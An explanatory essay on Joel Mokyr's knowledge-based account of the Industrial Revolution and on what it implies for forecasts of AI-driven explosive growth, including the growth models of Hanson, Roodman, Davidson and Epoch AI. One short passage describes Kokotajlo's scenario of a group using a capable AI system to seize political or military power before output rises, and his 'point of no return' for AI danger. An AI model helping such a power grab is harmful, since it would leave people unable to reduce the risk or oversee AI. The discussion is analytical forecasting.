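# What knowledge-driven accounts of industrialization imply for AI-accelerated growth

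## What does the knowledge-based account of industrialization claim?

The Industrial Revolution transformed British manufacturing, mining and transport between about 1760 and 1850. Cotton spinning moved from cottages into mechanized factories, ironmasters learned to smelt with coke instead of charcoal, and steam engines, first used to pump water out of mines, came to drive mills and then locomotives. Parts of Western Europe and North America followed within a few decades. Economic historians have proposed many causes, including coal, high wages, overseas trade, secure property and an unusual supply of skilled craftsmen. Joel Mokyr of Northwestern University, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues instead that the decisive change was in how eighteenth-century Europeans produced, shared and applied knowledge of the natural world.

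The account is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers are building AI systems to do scientific and technical research. If a better supply of knowledge raised economic growth once, such systems might raise it again. How strongly the history supports that inference depends on what Mokyr claims knowledge did and what he attributes to other causes.

Growth before the Industrial Revolution was slow. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025), which draws on the Nobel committee's charts, income per person less than doubled between 1300 and 1700 but has risen about eight- to tenfold since 1800. These figures imply growth of less than 0.2% a year in the first period and about 1% a year in the second, enough to double income about every seventy years. The change after 1760 was gradual. New techniques had to spread across regions and trades, so national income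 per person responded late.

Earlier growth also tended not to last. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, observes that growth before 1750 occurred mostly in small areas, such as successful city states, and came mainly from better law, credit and trade. Technology changed too slowly and too locally to sustain growth, and war or other shocks could undo the gains. The prosperity of Venice and the Dutch Republic, for example, had disappeared by 1800. Mokyr therefore thinks we need to explain both the burst of clever machines in the 1760s and 1770s and why technology changed even faster in the nineteenth century, when earlier experience suggested the burst would fade.

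### Useful knowledge

Mokyr's central term is *useful knowledge*, meaning knowledge of natural regularities and of techniques that people can use in production. He deliberately makes it much broader than science. Historians had long looked for the physics of Galileo and Newton in eighteenth-century workshops and found very little of it. Alessandro Nuvolari's survey of Mokyr's work, *Innovation as economic history* (2026), cites the historian Donald Cardwell's remark that nothing in the new textile machines would have puzzled Archimedes. Mokyr largely accepts this finding, since most advances in physics, chemistry and biology came too late to affect the industrial changes of the late eighteenth century. But he thinks the search was too narrow, because it counted only theory. Eighteenth-century investigators spent enormous effort describing things they could not yet explain. They measured and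 tabulated the properties of materials "from iron to bricks to molasses", the right fertilizer for a given soil, the best temperature in a vessel and the quickest route across an ocean.

Useful knowledge comes in two kinds. *Propositional knowledge* is knowledge of how nature behaves, including both scientific theory and catalogued facts and observations. *Prescriptive knowledge* is knowledge of how to make or do something, and consists of techniques and designs, such as a recipe or an engineering drawing. Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its *epistemic base*. This knowledge explains why the technique works and so guides its improvement. The base can be very thin. Eighteenth-century physicians could learn that fresh citrus fruit prevents scurvy while knowing nothing of vitamin C. Their epistemic base was only the observation that the fruit worked, so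 they could not easily tell which other foods would also work, or why a preserved juice might fail.

The water-wheel experiments of John Smeaton (1724–1792), an English engineer, show the two kinds of knowledge used together. Water-wheels were ancient, and every millwright could build one. The two main types were the undershot wheel, which a stream pushes from below, and the overshot wheel, which turns under the weight of water falling into buckets near its top. In *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind*, a paper he read to the Royal Society in 1759, Smeaton pointed out that a person reasoning without experiment might expect the same water falling the same distance to do the same work on either wheel.

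Smeaton experimented on a model wheel two feet across. A hand pump kept the water in a cistern at a constant height, a sluice released it onto the wheel, and the axle wound up a cord that lifted a pan of weights. He added weight a pound at a time and counted the turns. In one series the wheel made 45 turns a minute with four pounds in the pan and 30 turns with eight pounds, and it stopped at twelve pounds. He measured the work done by multiplying weight by turns, and it peaked at eight pounds. He then corrected for friction and compared the result with the power he calculated for the falling water. From 27 such series on undershot wheels and 16 on overshot wheels, he found that an undershot wheel at its best delivered about a third of the water's power, and an overshot wheel about two thirds.

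This is propositional knowledge, a regularity in nature that holds whether or not anyone builds a mill. It translates directly into prescriptions. A millwright should build an overshot wheel where the water falls far enough, and one who must build an undershot wheel should load it so that its rim moves at about two fifths of the speed of the water. Smeaton made most of the experiments in 1752 and 1753, but he warned that a model may mislead and held them back until he had tried his conclusions on full-sized machines.

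Nuvolari notes that Smeaton, more than James Watt, is the emblematic figure in Mokyr's story, because he cared about which design worked best and not necessarily about why. Smeaton's 1759 paper does offer some explanations, however. He found that the force of the water on an undershot wheel was more than double what theory predicted, and he traced the error to the theorists' assumption that the wheel ran in an open river, where water can escape around the floats, rather than in a closed channel like his. He also suggested that undershot wheels performed poorly because water striking a surface loses part of its power in changing shape. A full theory of energy was still almost a century away, but a practical engineer's measurements had widened the epistemic base of the water-wheel.

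### Access costs

Smeaton's tables would have done little for industry if he had kept them to himself. Knowledge that one person keeps secret is formally part of what a society knows, but it has almost no economic value. Mokyr therefore gives equal weight to *access cost*, the money, time and effort a person needs to find and use knowledge that someone already has. A mill owner with a problem must learn that an answer exists, find out who can supply it most cheaply, obtain it by reading, travelling or hiring an expert, and then judge whether to believe it. Any of these steps can stop him if it takes too much money, time or effort.

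To get the knowledge he needed, Smeaton taught himself French so he could read French writers on hydraulics, and he travelled to the Netherlands to study wind power. Over the century, such knowledge became easier for many people to get, partly because transport improved. The coach from London to Edinburgh took ten to twelve days in the mid-1750s and 45.5 hours in 1836, and letters and skilled workers also travelled more easily. Publishers produced technical dictionaries, manuals and encyclopedias, which Mokyr likens to search engines. Between 10,000 and 12,000 men in eighteenth-century France belonged to learned societies that dealt at least partly with science. People could also hire consultants. Coal owners, for instance, hired "viewers" to advise them on sinking and running a mine, and often had one viewer check another's advice, which made it easier to trust.

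Printing alone cannot account for the fall. Mokyr points out that if it could, the Industrial Revolution might have come in the sixteenth century. He attributes much of the fall to a change in how people who knew things dealt with people who made things. For most of history a social gulf had separated the two groups. In the Lunar Society of Birmingham, a small club of the later eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Priestley met regularly with the engineer James Watt and the manufacturers Matthew Boulton and Josiah Wedgwood. Mokyr uses the term *Industrial Enlightenment* for the wider movement to gather and spread useful knowledge and apply it to production. It involved a small minority, thousands of people or perhaps a few tens of thousands across industrializing Europe, but he thinks that was enough because competition forced the rest to follow.

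Some useful knowledge is *tacit skill*, practical ability that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Mokyr acknowledges that much of the important knowledge in eighteenth-century industry was tacit, and that itinerant craftsmen spread it by teaching their trade in person. The historian John R. Harris went further. He doubted that books and journals mattered much in the early stages of the Industrial Revolution, and thought that French steelmakers had even suffered from listening to scientists. Mokyr replies that Harris was looking at how workmen passed techniques to one another, whereas books and journals carried the propositional knowledge that a select few needed to adapt and refine those techniques. This is a fair account of how techniques improved, but skilled people were still needed to build the improved machines.

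### Why invention did not die out

The argument starts from the distinction between a *macroinvention*, a radically new idea without clear precedent, and the many *microinventions* that make it cheaper, more reliable and fit for other uses. Macroinventions need little theory. James Hargreaves, who devised the spinning jenny, was a tinkerer, and Mark Koyama's Econlib entry on Mokyr notes that his machine did not rest on any broader scientific principle. But most of the gain in productivity comes from microinventions, which are harder to make when the epistemic base is thin. Improvers who do not know why a device works must proceed by trial and error. Understanding it helps them find faults faster, adapt the device to new conditions and avoid attempts that cannot succeed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, for example, thermodynamics could show that John Ericsson's "caloric" engine of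 1853, which he meant to use the same heat repeatedly, was impossible.

A wider base of knowledge raises output only if the people improving techniques can access it, so the next step in the account is that access became easier. For example, the Scottish iron industry benefited from the French chemist Gay-Lussac's calculation of how far gases expand when heated, which he had made for quite different purposes. James Neilson had learned of this calculation. His hot blast, which dates from 1828, saved fuel in iron furnaces by heating the air beforehand, and he used laboratory experiments to persuade Scottish ironmasters to try it.

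The last step is feedback, in which theory and practice each make the other more productive. The steam engine is the standard example. The Scottish chemist William Cullen had found that water in a vacuum boils even when tepid. This finding helped Watt see why existing engines wasted so much steam, and why the steam should condense in a separate vessel. Engineers later argued over the merits of high-pressure and low-pressure engines, and that debate led the French engineer Sadi Carnot to the beginnings of thermodynamics. James Joule and William Rankine's work on thermodynamics then led to the two-cylinder compound engine for ships.

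Without this loop, Mokyr argues, the inventions of the 1760s and 1770s would have spread and workers would have got better at using them, but progress would then have run into diminishing returns, as it had before. Because of the loop, each round of improvement also added to the knowledge available for the next. *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of the Nobel prize, sums up the argument by saying that for innovations to follow one another in a self-generating process, people must know why something works as well as that it works.

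Mokyr's argument is mainly about why growth continued, and only in a weaker sense about why it began. He readily grants that many of the early inventions owed little to science. The argument is also about Europe as a whole, and because the Enlightenment reached from Scotland to southern Italy and Russia, it cannot by itself explain why Britain industrialized before France or the Netherlands. Mokyr therefore adds other causes, including a more practical British version of the Enlightenment and a large stock of skilled mechanics. The economic historian Robert Allen favours an explanation based on prices, in which high wages and cheap coal made the new machines profitable in Britain earlier than elsewhere. Nuvolari thinks it plausible that the two accounts are complementary, with knowledge giving people the ability to invent machines and prices giving them a reason to adopt them.

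The evidence for the theory consists largely of case histories, which show that the feedback took place but cannot easily show how much growth it caused. Economists have only more recently tried to test that statistically. Mokyr acknowledges that most of what the learned societies did was wasted effort, and that a manufacturer who consulted scientists may have prospered for other reasons. The claim about access to knowledge has some quantitative support. Nuvolari cites Dowey (2017), who catalogued British learned societies, public libraries, mechanics' institutes and similar bodies and found that they were an important determinant of a county's inventive activity, though inventive counties may also have founded more libraries.

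### Two readings of the history for AI

Forecasts about AI often conflate AI takeoff with explosive growth, but the comparison with industrialization requires us to distinguish them. *AI takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to far more capable AI, and it is called "fast" or "slow" depending on how long it takes. *Explosive growth* usually means growth in world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

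Rapid improvement in AI abilities and rapid growth in output don't imply each other. AI systems might far surpass human ability within a year while factories, power stations and hospitals changed at their usual pace. Conversely, systems with merely human ability might raise output very quickly if firms could run enormous numbers of them cheaply. The Industrial Revolution is evidence about how new knowledge turns into production, and only indirectly about how quickly a machine's abilities can improve. It also calls for some caution about how large an acceleration to expect, since the one Mokyr explains brought growth per person to only about 1% a year.

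On one reading of the history, a lack of knowledge held growth back. Craftsmen, capital and willing buyers were present, or appeared quickly once there was something worth building, but understanding of which techniques would work and why was scarce. If this is right, AI that automates research acts directly on the limit. It widens epistemic bases in many fields at once, and AI that can answer an engineer's question in plain language also lowers access costs. Growth should then speed up roughly in step with discovery.

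On the other reading, knowledge was necessary but something else was scarcer: the skill to build what inventors had conceived, the attitudes that made people want to improve things, or the willingness of firms and households to adopt the results. On that reading, automated research speeds up only one stage of a longer process. Mokyr's wording is compatible with both readings, because he names the "effective deployment" of knowledge in production as the primary cause of modern growth, and that phrase covers both having the knowledge and using it.

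Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new technique takes 10 years to discover, training enough people to make and maintain the equipment takes another 20, and widespread adoption takes 30 more. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the time from the start of research to general use would fall from 60 years to 51, or by 15%. Even instant discovery would cut it only to 50. AI could save much more time if it also shortened the later stages, for example by teaching mechanics, operating machines that would otherwise need trained workers, or helping firms reorganize around the new technique.

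| Assumption | Discovery (years) | Training (years) | Adoption (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 1 | 20 | 30 | 51 |
| Discovery ten times faster, later stages twice as fast | 1 | 10 | 15 | 26 |
| All three stages ten times faster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Halving the time for training and adoption saves another 25 years, compared with nine years from the tenfold gain in research.

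The example follows a single technique, but growth depends on a stream of them. Suppose researchers used to complete one discovery every ten years and now complete one every year. The first of the faster discoveries still needs 50 years to pass through training and adoption. After that, if makers and users can take on many techniques at once, a new one will come into general use every year instead of every decade, and growth will eventually be much faster even though each technique spreads no faster than before. But if the same mechanics and firms must absorb them all and can manage only one a decade, nine of every ten discoveries will wait and growth will hardly change.

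## How have AI forecasters used the Industrial Revolution as a precedent?

AI forecasters cite the Industrial Revolution mainly as evidence that an economy's growth rate can change by a large factor. World output now grows by about 3% a year, but history includes at least one great acceleration, which makes another seem less far-fetched than recent decades alone would suggest. Forecasters disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was one step in a short series of jumps or part of an acceleration that had been under way for thousands of years. Their arguments also give knowledge very different roles, so Mokyr's explanation supports some of them much better than others.

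### Growth modes and continuous acceleration

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that world output has grown in a sequence of *growth modes*, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly constant pace. In his account, output doubled about every quarter of a million years in hunter-gatherer societies and about every thousand years in farming societies, and it doubles about every fifteen years in the industrial economy. Each mode was roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode followed this pattern, output would double about every 55 days.

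Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson thought they were only weak evidence for a third. They also differed in his fitted model, where farming replaced hunting but industry complemented farming, which made the change to industry smoother. The model has no term for knowledge, and it would fit equally well whatever had caused growth to speed up in the two transitions.

Hanson addressed AI directly in a separate 2001 model. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), expensive machines in the model at first do only the tasks where they have the greatest advantage over people, and later do most jobs. Output grows by 4.3% a year before the change and by around 40% a year after it, which is roughly how fast computing capacity was improving. Growth accelerates because machines take over work, and does not require them to make discoveries.

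David Roodman's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy treats the same history as one continuous process. He fitted an equation to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without its random term, the equation is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

Here Y is gross world product, dY/dt is its increase per year, and s, B and δ are constants that Roodman estimated from the data. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B + δ. This rate would be constant if B were zero, as with compound interest, but it rises with the size of the economy if B is positive. Roodman estimated B at a little over one half, so the growth rate roughly doubles each time the economy quadruples.

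Output that follows this equation reaches infinity on a definite date, because each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose B is one half, δ is zero and the first doubling takes 20 years. The next takes about 14 years, and the ones after that take about 10, 7 and 5. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 68 years. In Roodman's fitted model, the median date for infinite output was 2047.

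A finite planet cannot produce infinite output, so the date shows only that the equation must stop holding before then. It does not show whether growth would first become much faster, level off or turn into a collapse. The equation may already have stopped holding. World growth has not risen since the mid-twentieth century, although the economy has become several times larger. For output to reach infinity in 2047 in the simplified version above, it would have had to be growing by about 7% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate.

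Roodman's model also includes a random term, so the date of takeoff varies between runs. In repeated runs of the fitted model from its ancient starting point, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of cases. So even if Roodman's equation is right, it doesn't imply that the takeoff had to come in the eighteenth century.

Roodman's equation has output as its only variable, so it does not represent knowledge separately. The usual justification is the economist Michael Kremer's argument that a larger population has more ideas, which allow it to support still more people. On this view, the Industrial Enlightenment was at most one episode in a process that had been under way since the first farmers.

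### AI as a replacement for workers

An account based on population also has to explain why growth stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offered an explanation and used it to argue that AI might restart the acceleration. He argues that for most of the last 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology were all *accumulable*, meaning that their stocks grew when output grew. More food supported more people, who made more tools and had more ideas, and these raised output again. The demographic transition broke this loop around 1900, because birth rates fell as countries became richer and extra output no longer led to extra people.

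AI could restore the loop if firms could spend extra output on chips and electricity and get the equivalent of extra workers. Knowledge is still essential, since more workers raise growth partly by having more ideas. But people became the scarce input in the twentieth century, and AI matters because it would relieve that scarcity.

Davidson was uncertain about the outcome. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if developers build sufficiently advanced AI. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he also gave at least a 25% probability that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years, growing by about 1.4% a year.

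Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments on whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution had. They measured the 30% threshold against the highest output of any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster would not count. They identified increasing returns to scale, a fast-growing AI workforce and rapid automation as the drivers.

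Increasing returns would arise if AI could do any work that people do. An economy that doubled its machines, including the computers that run AI, could then roughly double its output with existing techniques. Some of those machines would also do research and improve the techniques, so output would more than double. Output, Y, would then follow dY/dt ∝ Y^c, with c greater than one. This equation has the same form as Roodman's, but Erdil and Besiroglu derive it from a theory of production instead of fitting it to ancient data. New ideas become harder to find, but using an estimate of that difficulty for the United States, they calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines alone raised output by only about 60%.

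A growing AI workforce could produce explosive growth even if technology stood still. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computing operations a second. At the hardware prices they use, running that much computation for a year costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, this would be the price of an AI worker as productive as the average American worker. Firms could then reinvest their output in more AI workers. In their model, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if it saved at least 20% of its output, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country.

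The conclusion depends heavily on an AI worker costing $15,000. By the same formula, explosive growth would require a saving rate of about 32% if an AI worker cost $30,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced if one cost $150,000. Estimates of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the calculation shows that explosive growth is possible without new technology but is little help in judging how likely it is.

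The remaining driver is rapid automation. If AI took over a large share of the world's work within a few years, the whole gain in output would come in those years, and growth could exceed 30% a year before dropping back.

Of these arguments, only the one from increasing returns depends on AI producing new knowledge. The other two would hold even if AI used only the techniques that existed when it arrived. If Mokyr's history is right, it therefore gives some reason to take the argument from increasing returns seriously, but it gives little support to the other two, because eighteenth-century Britain had no way to manufacture workers.

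Erdil and Besiroglu also evaluate nine counterarguments. Several concern limits on what AI workers could achieve. Land, energy and some kinds of capital may be hard to expand quickly, automation may proceed slowly, and customers may prefer goods and services that people provide. Developers may also be unable to make AI systems reliably do what users intend, which would discourage firms from giving them work. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that many objectors never calculate how much growth their proposed limit would still allow. The complaint is reasonable, but it does not show that the limits would allow much growth.

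Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously. Governments could restrict AI training or reserve certain jobs for people, but to keep growth down for long, they would probably have to coordinate worldwide despite strong incentives to defect. According to Discover's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy*, the two researchers use the example of England, which forbade skilled workers to emigrate in order to stop its industrial techniques from spreading, but the techniques spread anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn against much confidence in that figure, partly because it relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

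### Was growth already accelerating?

Roodman's curve depends on figures for periods that left almost no economic records. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined where such figures come from. He was testing the claim that, from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of total output tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. He found very little support for the claim. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but the evidence does not show that it had been rising steadily before then. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

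Even modest errors in such estimates can greatly change the growth rates calculated from them. Suppose historians believe that the world's population doubled between AD 1 and 1500, which is growth of 0.046% a year. If the population in AD 1 was really one and a half times their estimate, growth was only 0.019% a year, less than half as fast. An error of this size can make an acceleration between two ancient periods disappear.

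Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. The economy may have begun to behave differently once some barrier to growth gave way or society passed some threshold. Such a change need not belong to a series, so it gives much less reason to expect another. He does not claim to have established this, and he describes our ignorance of early growth rates as significant. He also suspects, from what he admits was shallow reading about agricultural history, that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to premodern growth.

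In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to use. But he argued that discarding them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without adding any for separate jumps. He also argued that a model with three growth modes has more constants to adjust than Roodman's equation, so a good fit is less impressive. He added that the model fits badly after 1500, when the data are better and growth appears to have sped up gradually. Another commenter gave less weight to the number of constants and found jumps more believable because he could name specific events that might have caused them.

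Christiano also explained how a sector growing at a steady rate can cause a sudden acceleration in national output. Even a fast-growing sector barely affects the total until it makes up a sizeable share of it. Suppose the automated part of an economy doubles every year or two. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds around five percentage points to annual growth, and one doubling later it adds around ten.

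In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that the claim that growth "tended" to rise with the size of the economy was too vague to test, because it does not assign a probability to any particular history. A testable version must also state how random shocks arise and how their effects carry forward from one decade to the next. Roodman had tried to supply such a version.

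Forecasters have not settled whether the Industrial Revolution began a new growth mode or continued an old pattern. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still treats a series of distinct modes as the main alternative to accelerating growth. In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, the research group AI Impacts plotted world output against doubling time and found the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, but it called its analysis very crude and took no position. Besiroglu told the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) that he too thought the answer was unclear. His case for explosive growth can hold either way, because it relies on what AI workers could do and not on a fitted curve.

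### How large was the British acceleration?

Britain's growth record is more reliable than the ancient world's, because historians have estimated British output per person back to the thirteenth century. The economist Matt Clancy, who had earlier debated explosive growth with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*, used British figures in July 2026 to ask what a jump in growth like Britain's would mean today. He started from per-person growth of 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913. Income per person would double in about 990 years at the earlier rate, about 68 years at the later rate, and 2.6 years at 30% a year.

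The British rise is nearly fifteenfold, but it amounts to only 0.95 percentage points. Clancy measures it against the usual variation in growth from one year to the next. An economy whose growth normally swings by several points a year has experienced a smaller change, by this measure, than a steadier economy with the same rise. He then applies a jump of the same relative size to today's frontier economies, meaning the richest and most technically advanced countries:

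new growth rate = present rate + 0.95 × (present variation ÷ earlier variation)

The result is about 2.8% a year, which would double income per person in about 25 years. Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023) had reached a similar view more informally. It noted that growth during the Industrial Revolution was "hardly astonishing" and concluded that AI would most likely raise growth by a noticeable but not shocking amount.

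Scaling the same jump in other ways gives very different answers. The table assumes that income per person at the frontier now grows by 2% a year. It compares Clancy's starting rate of 0.07% with a starting rate of 0.2%, an estimate of trend growth over the longer period from 1270 to 1770.

| How the jump carries over to today | Starting from 0.07% a year | Starting from 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
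| Same rise in percentage points | 2.95% | 2.82% |
| Same ratio | 29% | 10% |

A forecaster who multiplies growth by the same ratio as in British history can get almost exactly to explosive growth, while one who adds the same number of percentage points predicts an improvement that many people would hardly notice. The ratio is sensitive to error because it divides by the growth rate in the starting period, which is close to zero and which nobody knows accurately. Changing the starting period cuts the ratio-based forecast by about two thirds but barely alters the forecast from adding points.

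Clancy's measure avoids dividing by the early growth rate, but it relies on year-to-year variation, which can change his forecast for reasons unrelated to technology. Growth in medieval England varied with harvests, epidemics and wars, and errors in the surviving records add to the variation. If better records showed that the true variation was half as large, the same jump in growth would count as twice as big, and the increase Clancy expects from AI would double. Modern economies are also steadier, partly because they depend less on the harvest, and this lowers his forecast without giving any reason to think AI is less powerful.

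Variation would be the right measure if the causes of year-to-year swings in growth also determined how far a new technology could permanently raise it, and it is hard to see why they would. The 2.8% figure is still a useful comparison with the ratio, because it shows that a forecaster can assume AI will repeat the British acceleration and get a result far below 30%.

British growth per person also understates how much the whole economy sped up, because the population was growing quickly too. The economic historian Knick Harley estimates that growth per person rose from 0.33% a year in 1770–1815 to 0.86% in 1815–1841, while total income growth rose from 1.31% to 2.33%. The 30% threshold for explosive growth refers to total output. The distinction might matter less with AI, because extra AI workers would raise output without adding to the number of people who share it.

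### Output as a measure of AI takeoff

Some forecasters have used output to define AI takeoff as well as to predict its effects. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that output may respond too late, or for the wrong reasons, to measure what matters most about a takeoff. He is concerned with the point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce the danger from AI.

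More capable AI could lead both to faster growth and to a point of no return, but one might take longer than the other. To raise world output, firms would have to design products, build factories and compete with established businesses. A group using AI to seize political or military power might need far less time. Kokotajlo imagines a government that builds an AI system with human-level ability that costs $10,000 an hour to run. The system would be too expensive to replace many workers, so output would rise slowly, but it might still be clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents. In another of his scenarios, AI improves gradually, with plenty of warning, but growth still jumps from 3% a year to 300% because firms take years to deploy profitable robots and self-driving cars that researchers already know how to build.

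Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet by his figures world output had barely begun to accelerate. A reply pointed out that world totals don't show what was happening in Europe. The United Kingdom's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by earlier standards, and by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. The reply concluded that anyone watching the leading economies could have seen the change coming. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened his historical example, but he still thought that growth and the point of no return could come years apart.

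### Why the cause matters

The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that forecasters should identify the mechanism behind the Industrial Revolution and ask how far it is at work now, rather than extrapolate the current growth of AI revenue. It considers extrapolation unreliable because a high growth rate today is very weak evidence that the growth can continue once the industry is ten times larger. It proposes substitution as the mechanism. Production came to depend less on land, which people could not easily expand, and AI might similarly make production depend less on human labour.

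Forecasts that start from AI's abilities also need assumptions of this kind. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes three scenarios from the economics team at the AI company Anthropic. In the modest one, American output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme one, it is 32.4% higher and growth reaches 15% a year, though Anthropic does not present this as a prediction. The scenarios differ in what AI can do, how much it does without human help and how quickly firms adopt it, and we cannot judge which scenario to believe from nineteenth-century British growth rates.

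The rise in growth from 0.07% to 1.02% a year could have had several causes, and the easing of a shortage of useful knowledge is only one of them. If the important change was an escape from dependence on land, cheap AI labour might bring a similar acceleration with very little new science. If growth began when a barrier fell, such as the social gulf between scholars and craftsmen, AI cannot remove that barrier again. To distinguish between these explanations, forecasters need other evidence, such as whether growth followed soon after the new knowledge appeared.

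## Why did growth come so long after the knowledge?

Europeans had printed books from about 1450, but income per person began to grow quickly only after 1800. The new science of the seventeenth century came in between. In 1638 Galileo published his analysis of why large structures fail more easily than small ones, Robert Boyle experimented with the air pump around 1660, and Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687. Lecturers were explaining Newton's physics to English audiences by the early 1700s. The French *Encyclopédie* began to appear in 1751, and the Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce was founded in London in 1754. The spinning jenny and Watt's separate condenser followed in the 1760s, yet British income per person grew by only about a third of a percent a year between 1770 and 1815.

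The delay is awkward for a theory in which knowledge drives growth. It has two parts, which may have different causes. Roughly three centuries passed between the first printed books and the famous machines of the Industrial Revolution, and about another half-century passed before national income grew fast. The first part would be shorter if Paul Bouscasse and colleagues are right that English productivity began to grow around 1600.

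Printing made books cheaper to copy, but this helped craftsmen only if the books contained something useful to them. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print began to narrow the gap between universities and townspeople as early as the sixteenth century, though she conceded that the effect of early technical books on science and technology was open to question. Mokyr, in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, thinks the books' topics, language and accessibility affected access costs as much as the press did.

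### Was early theory any use to makers?

Some early theory was wrong. Followers of Aristotle held that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could lift water to any height, but such pumps failed above about ten metres. When shipwrights and bridge builders enlarged a successful design in proportion, it sometimes broke, because weight grows with the cube of a structure's length while the strength of its beams grows only with the square. But a false theory could also give good results. Mokyr mentions people who drained swamps because they believed that bad air caused malaria. Draining the swamps also removed the mosquitoes that spread it.

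Historians can find examples of both kinds, so the economist Julius Koschnick looked for a pattern in nearly everything printed in England. His paper, *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2026), tests Mokyr's claim that the two kinds of knowledge began to reinforce each other only in the eighteenth century. It uses about 286,000 titles published between 1600 and 1800 and short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. The titles are informative because English publishers filled the front page of a book with a summary averaging 55 words. The title of a 1728 algebra book, for example, includes a list of the types of equation it covers and a promise that readers can learn to solve them "without a master".

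Koschnick's category of propositional knowledge consists of encyclopedias and works on applied physics, astronomy, mathematics and chemistry. His category of prescriptive knowledge consists of technical books on trades and farming, works on navigation and scientific instruments, and patents. He left out medicine and the life sciences. These choices reduced the data to about 11,000 titles and patents, and his main comparisons use 3,119 prescriptive and 2,940 propositional ones.

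A language model then converted each title into a list of 768 numbers, so that titles with similar meanings had similar lists. Koschnick used a model trained mainly on English from before 1800 and trained it further on the titles and patents. A model trained on modern English might represent some terms wrongly, because "fire engine" once meant a steam engine, and chemists once took phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, as seriously as any other chemical idea.

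He scored each title for innovativeness as follows:

innovativeness = similarity to later titles in its field ÷ similarity to earlier titles in its field

The numerator is a book's average similarity to the 20 most similar titles from the next 20 years, and the denominator is its average similarity to the 20 most similar titles from all earlier years. For example, a book on brewing with an average similarity of 0.66 to the later titles and 0.60 to the earlier ones would score 1.1, which means that later technical writing resembled the book more than earlier technical writing did.

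Koschnick scored borrowing separately. He measured how closely the brewing book resembled propositional works of the previous 20 years, then divided the result by the same measure for the 20 recent technical titles most like it. A score above one means that the book was closer to the science of its day than those titles had been. He then tested whether titles that borrowed more were also more innovative, after allowing for differences in field, year and title length. The table uses his estimates to show the change in innovativeness associated with twice as much borrowing.

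| Period | Prescriptive titles borrowing from propositional knowledge | Propositional titles borrowing from prescriptive knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1660–1679 | −10% | −1% |
| 1680–1699 | −11% | +1% |
| 1700–1719 | −8% | −1% |
| 1720–1739 | 0% | +1% |
| 1740–1759 | +9% | +10% |
| 1760–1779 | +11% | +8% |

Practical books that drew on theory were less innovative than comparable books until about 1720 and more innovative from about 1740. Drawing on practice had no link with innovation in theoretical books before 1740 and a positive one afterwards. All the estimates from 1740 onwards are statistically significant, as are those for practical books between 1680 and 1719. For patents, there was no clear link until 1760 and then a gain of about 9%. However, Koschnick found no significant link for patents in textiles, the industry most associated with the Industrial Revolution.

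A change in how people wrote might have produced the same pattern. If all authors gradually adopted a learned style, for example, ambitious technical books might have come to resemble scientific ones without using any science. Koschnick checked for this with placebo tests that measured borrowing from fields that should not have helped. The link did not strengthen over time for poetry, drama, travel writing and other unrelated subjects, or for philosophy or law. He then tried all the other subjects in the catalogue. For 1760–1779, none had as strong a link as the one between propositional and prescriptive knowledge, a result that chance would produce about once in 45 times. For 1740–1759, only medicine had a stronger link, as a source for propositional works, and medicine arguably belongs with propositional knowledge.

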